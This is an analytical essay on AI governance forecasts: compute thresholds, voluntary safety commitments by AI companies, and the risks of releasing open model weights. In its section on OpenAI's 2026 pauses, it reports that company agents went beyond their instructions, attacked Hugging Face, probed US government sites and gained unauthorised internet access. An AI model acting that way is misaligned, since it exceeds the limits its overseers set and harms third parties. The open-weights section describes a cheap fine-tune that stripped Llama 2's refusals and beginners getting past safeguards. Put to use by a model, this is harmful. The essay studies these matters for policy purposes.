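The 10²⁵ threshold missed some of the best models of early 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, and at least three were probably below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Llama model of that size was just under the threshold. Alibaba's QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters and would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

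Hooker was right, then, that small models would catch up with much larger ones. This doesn't show that the threshold also missed dangerous models, because a model can be among the best available without being able to cause large-scale harm.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, is one way to stay below a compute threshold. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the smaller model could be nearly as capable as the larger one and still use less than 10²⁵ FLOP. EU lawmakers partly anticipated this with a recital in the Act that counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total. But generating text takes much less compute than training. At two operations per parameter per token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could generate a trillion tokens with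 about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

Post-training caused more trouble for Heim and Koessler's forecasts. In September 2024, four months after their paper appeared, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work on a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI stopped estimating such models' training compute from their test scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. It thinks the small ones, such as o3-mini, were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In OpenAI's own tests, o3-mini was far better at competition mathematics than GPT-4.5, a conventional model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but much worse at recalling facts.

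The forecast about leapfrogging was therefore partly right. On some tasks a small model overtook one that had used at least six times as much compute, but six times is less than one order of magnitude, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the true gap. The expectation of gradual change was less accurate. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run also depended on post-training continuing to use little compute. When they wrote, post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%.

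Larger training runs still matter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up was not over, although the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 had added to doubts about scaling. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Compute used when people run a model does not count towards either threshold. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens of working before it answers a question, instead of 100. That answer takes about a hundred times as much compute, and the extra working may let the model solve a harder problem, but its training total stays the same. Fine-tuning is another gap, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), because it can change what a model does while typically using less than 1% of the compute in the original run.

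### What became of the rules

| Rule | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed September 2025, in effect since January 2026 |
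| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

Biden's order contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked it along with many of Biden's other orders when he took office. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have exceeded the order's general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly released model is known to have crossed that threshold while the order was in force, although one had probably crossed the lower threshold for biology. Companies also had to report planned training runs, so officials may have learned something from the order, but there is no public record of what they learned.

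The repeal undermined an assumption that proponents seldom stated, that the rule would last long enough to work. Biden's export rules of January 2025 used the same 10²⁶ threshold and lasted only until May, when the Commerce Department abandoned them. The repeal doesn't show whether compute is a good proxy for risk, because even a perfect measure of danger would have been repealed if it had been in the same order.

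Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a compute threshold, SB 1047. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended ways to revise both the numbers and the metric. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. This revenue test protects small companies directly, without relying on the price of chips. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice.

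New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have directly addressed one of the loopholes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The European rule has lasted longest, but for its first year the Commission could not enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Older models have another year, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Uuk (2026), who helped to shape these provisions, writes in *ChatGPT Didn't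 Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that their effectiveness will remain unknown until someone tests the enforcement powers in practice.

Kumar and Manning warned that governments might not have enough staff for the growing number of models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. That is about one person per model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and less than half a person per model if the median forecast for the end of 2026 is right. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

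No government seems to have updated its threshold as promised. The Commerce Department had not changed the American threshold when Trump revoked the order 15 months after Biden issued it. The Commission kept 10²⁵ in its guidelines of July 2025 and does not appear to have changed it since. Legislators reopened the Act in 2026 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged that its changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

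Heim and Koessler had suggested reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months, and regulators fell far short of that. However, both texts made the duty to update conditional, so a regulator could argue that no change was needed. The forecast that thresholds would need updating looks correct for the European threshold, given how far the frontier has moved, but nobody had forecast that regulators would update them on time.

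### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Defenders can reply that critics are judging compute thresholds against a purpose they were never meant to serve. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only to select models for closer examination, and then to use tests of those models to decide which safeguards they need. They compared this with the EU's rules for online platforms, where passing 45 million monthly users triggers a duty to assess risks. Other proponents took the same position at the time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advised against using compute thresholds to decide directly whether a model's risk is acceptable.

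This defence is fair, because it was on record before the results came in. It also fits the European law, which lets a developer whose model is above the threshold try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. When the duties are light, applying them to a harmless model imposes little burden. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument for requirements such as registering a model with the government, and adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

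Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, agree that compute is easy to measure but consider it a poor proxy for many harms, because the same model can write children's stories or screen job applicants. They would regulate uses and their effects instead. Heim and Koessler also wanted separate rules for harms such as discrimination, so the two groups disagree mostly about how much rules for the models themselves can add. On catastrophic misuse, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the most advanced models, which had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

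The first model with a dangerous ability may be a large one, but smaller models can acquire the same ability later. A first filter can safely catch too many models, since closer tests will clear the harmless ones, but a dangerous model that it misses may never get those tests. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users, but only if somebody has examined the model closely enough to notice them.

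## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Governments asked AI companies for promises before any compute threshold took effect. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. No law enforces a voluntary commitment, so a company that breaks one risks embarrassment but not a fine.

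Proponents expected that a company would make a public promise and its staff would change their practices to keep it. Outsiders would check whether they had done so, and the company's models would become less dangerous as a result. Some proponents also hoped that legislators would later make the same practices compulsory for everyone.

### What proponents expected

The White House called the commitments "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". That statement gives no quantity or date, so it is hardly a forecast of effects. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists what the companies agreed to do. The companies would test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also label AI-generated audio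 and images, report what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven of them, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had not signed the White House commitments. The aims were better risk management, more accountability and enough openness for outsiders to judge. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, a promise that was easy to check. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

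A frontier safety policy sets out which safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky had developed the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and later joined Anthropic and led the policy's 2026 revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalls three goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

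Other advocates remember expecting more from voluntary commitments. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an April post on the forum LessWrong, describes the plan that its author believes AI safety researchers were following in 2024. In this plan, conditional voluntary commitments were the leading way to buy time, which researchers would use to get AI systems to help with safety problems that people could not solve alone. The plan assumed there might be enough political will for commitments that allowed for pauses once the situation became truly dangerous. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one circle of researchers, not the whole field's.

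Both accounts are recollections, and what people wrote in 2023 partly supports each. Karnofsky wrote then that policies like Anthropic's could create wide agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be good, which he expected to make regulation easier. He did not predict that a company would stop on its own. But a reader could reasonably take Anthropic's original policy as a promise to pause. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

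### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and checked all 16 companies against them. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

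On average, companies earned just over half of the points. The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, but its company scores add up to 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%. Other versions of the paper give 52% and 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

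Companies did best on things that were cheap or good for business.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses the model is not suitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the White House listed | 2 |
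| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 20.8% with 11 zeros and no score above two thirds.) These low scores matter because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

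These scores measure what companies disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own and had little to protect. The July 2023 pledge covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could have ignored most of the commitments without breaking the pledge.

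Other features of the scoring made companies look better. Half of them made no audio or image models, yet they all received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without those 32 points, the overall share falls to 49%. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

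The wording of the commitments also left a lot to the scorers' judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions. Since companies earned about half of the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI would probably have described its models' abilities to customers even without the pledge. Scoring the same companies on documents from before July 2023 would have given a baseline.

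The White House's limited forecast was therefore only partly correct. Companies documented many of the promised steps, but most published nothing that outsiders could check about the promise most directly connected to catastrophic misuse. This evidence is not enough to judge whether the commitments reduced harm.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a much more precise pledge of its own in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind RLHF, led the team.

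Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20%.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was vague in two ways. The company did not say whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it becomes a smaller part of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have used the promised amount on safety research of some kind. Outsiders could not check that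 claim, because the company does not appear to have published any accounts of this use.

The available evidence suggests, though, that even the first step did not happen, since the team did not get the promised resources while it existed. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research in 2024, the year it disbanded the team. The point was correct under their rules, because OpenAI had published safety research. A high disclosure score can therefore be weak evidence that a company keeps a costly promise.

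### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge had about nine months to publish their safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed, so this part of the pledge required nothing new of them. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), released three days before the Paris summit, cited a policy from December 2023.

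The pledge seems to have mattered more to companies that did not already have a policy. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published policies in the week or so before the summit. xAI published a draft at the deadline and did not finish it until August. The deadline probably affected at least when they published. This is one of the few cases where a voluntary commitment had a visible effect, though a policy written to meet a deadline may not change much inside the company.

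Some signatories did not publish a policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such policies in early 2026. At least four of the 16 original signatories therefore still had none a year after the deadline. The number is probably higher, because the 12 include companies such as NVIDIA that were not among the original 16.

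### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is the best case for tracking a pledge inside a company, because Anthropic has publicly graded it. Under the original version, if tests showed that a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, included protection against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more.

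In its February assessment, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to build better safeguards. Its main example was a set of filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that this took a lot of coordination. Engineers had to fit the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partner companies to use them. He believes Anthropic's products would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy.

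Karnofsky's account is first-hand evidence that Anthropic's pledge changed its practices. He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, but he also reports results that don't flatter the company. He is unsure that the filters were worth all the effort, and he considers the policy's effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky is not convinced that this was a better use of time than broader security work.

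Anthropic also loosened some of its rules. In October 2024 it reported several small breaches of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the breaches added minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks that ASL-3 covered. That may be right, but a company that writes its own standard can change it shortly before having to meet it.

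The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

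Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, and they had moved slowly. Finally, some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require might be impossible for one company alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

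Karnofsky also argues that the old rules put pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could have forced the company to pause, possibly for years. He thinks people assess risk more honestly when the answer does not automatically stop the company's work. The argument is plausible, but it applies to almost any rule with consequences, including safety laws. Regulators in other fields usually deal with the problem by having someone other than the company do the assessment.

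The collective action problem was known well before 2026. In its first post on these policies, in 2023, METR warned that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested that companies include an exception. Anthropic's original policy had a narrow one for extreme emergencies. The second version, in October 2024, widened it to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky says he got two forecasts wrong, overestimating how much the tests would reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until somebody proved it safe.

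People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to a first attempt, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. He also wished the original policy had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

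Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision negatively but became more positive about it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

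By Anthropic's account, the conditions for a pause had not been met when it withdrew the promise, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. But the withdrawal showed people who had relied on the promise to forecast what Anthropic would do in 2027 or 2028 that it was a bad guide.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have shown that they can contain catastrophic risks. Neither condition applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic expects. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the policy again to make explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

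In place of the old rules, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. By April it had met two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. The new goals will be a better test, because launching a project is easier than succeeding at it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

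### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Karnofsky also wrote in his post that he did not believe any leading AI company would, on its own, pause or significantly slow its development because of a policy like Anthropic's, but OpenAI paused twice within eight months.

The first pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet more thoroughly and monitored more of its models' activity. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

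OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The policy requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. So the policy probably affected OpenAI's actions, as proponents had hoped, but it had not prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring all training and testing in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the policy.

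The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

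OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. That is a bad sign for the August safeguards, which included new controls to keep risky work off the internet. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

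These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop even though its competitors have not agreed to, but they are weaker evidence that pledges make companies stop. Both pauses followed incidents, and by September OpenAI was under pressure from lawmakers and technical experts. A company with no safety policy might have done the same to protect its reputation or to avoid another break-in.

Karnofsky's forecast has therefore held so far. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total and covered only part of OpenAI's work, and the policy was at most one of several causes. It is debatable whether 25 days is "a significant amount", but it is much less than the plan in *Have we already lost?* required, which was enough time to build AI systems that could help with safety research and then to use their results. The post concluded in April, before either pause, that many of the community's governance plans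 had failed.

### From pledges to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that the pledges were only ever a first step toward regulation. Anthropic says that frontier safety policies helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and considers this one of its own policy's successes. Williams and Freund make the stronger claim that the policies were a foundation for regulation in all three places.

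California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks much like those companies had been publishing voluntarily since 2023. They must also report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally. A company that ignores its own framework can now be fined. This fixes the most obvious weakness of a voluntary commitment, but the company still writes the framework.

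The EU's Code of Practice, an optional way to comply with the AI Act, is stricter than SB 53 on one important point. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Karnofsky had written in a post that no regulation came close to requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances, and a commenter cited this rule as a counterexample. The commenter has the better reading of the text. But each company decides for itself what counts as acceptable, using much the same method as in its voluntary policy, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

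It is harder to show that the pledges caused these laws. The laws came after the pledges, and legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Karnofsky reports from policy discussions that officials care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry. But the EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose models when Anthropic published its policy, and California might have written a similar law without an example to copy. The forecast that voluntary policies would feed into regulation was right in direction, but nobody can say how much the policies contributed to these laws.

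Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum that stronger laws could build on. He also allowed for a worse outcome, in which political support was weak and voluntary practices were the best anyone could get. So far, the worse outcome is closer to what has happened, especially in the United States. Legislators adopted the parts of these practices about writing and publishing policies, but mostly left out the specific safeguards and the pauses.

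Companies have since begun to separate what the law requires from what they do voluntarily. Anthropic has a legal compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a compliance document in May 2026 and explained that its own safety policy includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Companies can still withdraw such extra practices as easily as before. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

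## Releasing or withholding model weights

A company cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, because anyone with a copy can keep it, alter it and pass it on. A mistaken release is therefore harder to reverse than a safety promise or a badly chosen compute threshold. Supporters and opponents of release both say that their choice is safer.

### Two opposite forecasts

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a post called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models should be safer because many people can examine them, and that release would stop a few companies from holding all the power. He also wrote that spies could steal closed models anyway, and that an open ecosystem would give the United States and its democratic allies a lasting advantage. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry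 from 2025.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a 2023 open letter with more than 1,800 signatures, made a similar argument. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous". They expected openness to help independent researchers, regulators and new companies. Aaron Gokaslan, who had recreated GPT-2 as a student four years earlier, also signed it.

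Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) forecast the opposite in a paper on open weights and biological weapons. They argued that because nobody can stop outsiders from removing a published model's safeguards, releasing more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would give many people the ability to obtain pandemic viruses. They accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point. They wanted developers who release weights to insure against catastrophes and pay for any that result.

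| Forecast | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny makes open models safer | Zuckerberg, Mozilla | Outsiders learn little, or what they learn does not reach users |
| Release spreads power | Zuckerberg, Mozilla | The same few companies keep the best models |
| Release keeps democratic countries ahead | Zuckerberg | They fall behind, or stay ahead with closed models |
| Llama leads the industry from 2025 | Zuckerberg | Another company's model leads |
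| People strip the safeguards from released weights | Gopal and colleagues | Safeguards survive attempts to remove them |
| Release gives many people access to pandemic viruses | Gopal and colleagues | Very capable open models circulate and add little to what people can already do |

Only the forecast about Llama has a date.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the risk that the release adds to what existing tools and information allow. If someone uses an open model to cause harm, that does not by itself show that the release did harm, because the person might have caused the same harm without the model.

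The estimated harm from releasing a model's weights depends on the baseline. Suppose 100 frauds succeed each year when criminals have only the internet, 108 when they also have closed models, and 110 once somebody releases an open one. Language models have added ten frauds in total, but the release added only two of them. A critic who blames the release for all ten is using the wrong baseline, and so is a defender who assumes that closed models would have caused the other eight, if their developers could have blocked the criminals.

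*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
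| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. List existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Vast numbers of images, and real victims |
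| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Models also help defenders | Nobody can recall models that run on a laptop, though platforms can act against versions tuned for abuse |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Abuse continues on small or encrypted platforms |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the one by Gopal and colleagues. They pointed out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

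The framework's creators were not neutral, since at least nine of the 25 had signed Mozilla's letter. Still, their method is sound whoever uses it, and it led them to a conclusion about sexual images that did not help the case for openness. They acknowledge that it covers only risks somebody has already thought of and does not weigh those risks against the benefits of release.

Developers have been slow to adopt these baseline comparisons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not make them systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a model will cause, since people may later fine-tune it to weaken its safeguards further.

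### The American decision to wait

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the report on open weights that President Biden's order of October 2023 had requested. It considered restricting the release of powerful models, promoting it, or monitoring the risks while staying ready to act. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks by collecting and evaluating evidence, and to keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

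According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even for someone who could perfectly predict how well future models would perform. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to systems already available.

That caution makes the recommendation hard to fault as a forecast, but waiting works only if officials notice a danger before a developer publishes the model that causes it, and they may not. A later restriction protects people only from models that are still private. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for every customer, but no order could have switched off models whose weights were already published.

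The option to restrict model weights is also less useful than it was in 2024, because Chinese companies now publish the best open models. American officials can test those models, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and could limit their use in the United States, but they can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing the weights.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Gopal and colleagues tested Llama 2, whose largest version was then the largest language model with public weights. They compared Meta's version with one called "Spicy", which outsiders had fine-tuned to answer anything. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours posing as terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers picked this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it probably wouldn't spread.

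Meta's version of Llama 2 nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicy, an uncensored version, nearly always tried to help. Creating Spicy cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million for training Llama 2. Other people published uncensored versions of the smallest Llama 2 model within two days of its release.

The forecast that people would strip safeguards from released weights was correct, but it was easy to make because people had already begun doing so. The same is true of the warning that nobody can recall weights once they are released. In early 2023, Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as proof of how hard such limits are to enforce.

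But the comparison assumed that closed models would be safer than they have been. Gopal and colleagues treated Meta's refusals as a stand-in for a future closed model with near-perfect safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave beginners access to several models, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible weapons uses despite the safeguards. If a closed model will give the same help to anyone who asks, releasing an equally capable open one adds less risk than the 2023 experiment implied.

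The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, which is an advantage over publishing the weights. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had found and blocked risky biology research by scientists using Claude (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases support the argument that withholding weights lets a developer detect and block risky uses, but they do not show that Anthropic prevented an attack, and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

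### Biological weapons

None of the 17 participants obtained everything needed to get the virus, though one came very close. We cannot tell from the experiment how much the models helped, because no group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people ask language models for things they could have looked up, because asking is easier, and that ease affects what people attempt. That is a good reason to expect some effect, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

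*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the evidence and found little cause for alarm. It examined four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The one that suggested a danger had 9 to 12 participants and no comparison group that used only the internet. Studies by the research organisation RAND, with 45 people, and by OpenAI, with 100, had such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from using a model. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for one model without giving full details.

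Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early step toward a biological attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access. They concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The final version, presented at a conference in June 2025, kept that conclusion. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, two companies that publish model weights. Their conclusion applied to the models of the time, and they called for better studies of future ones.

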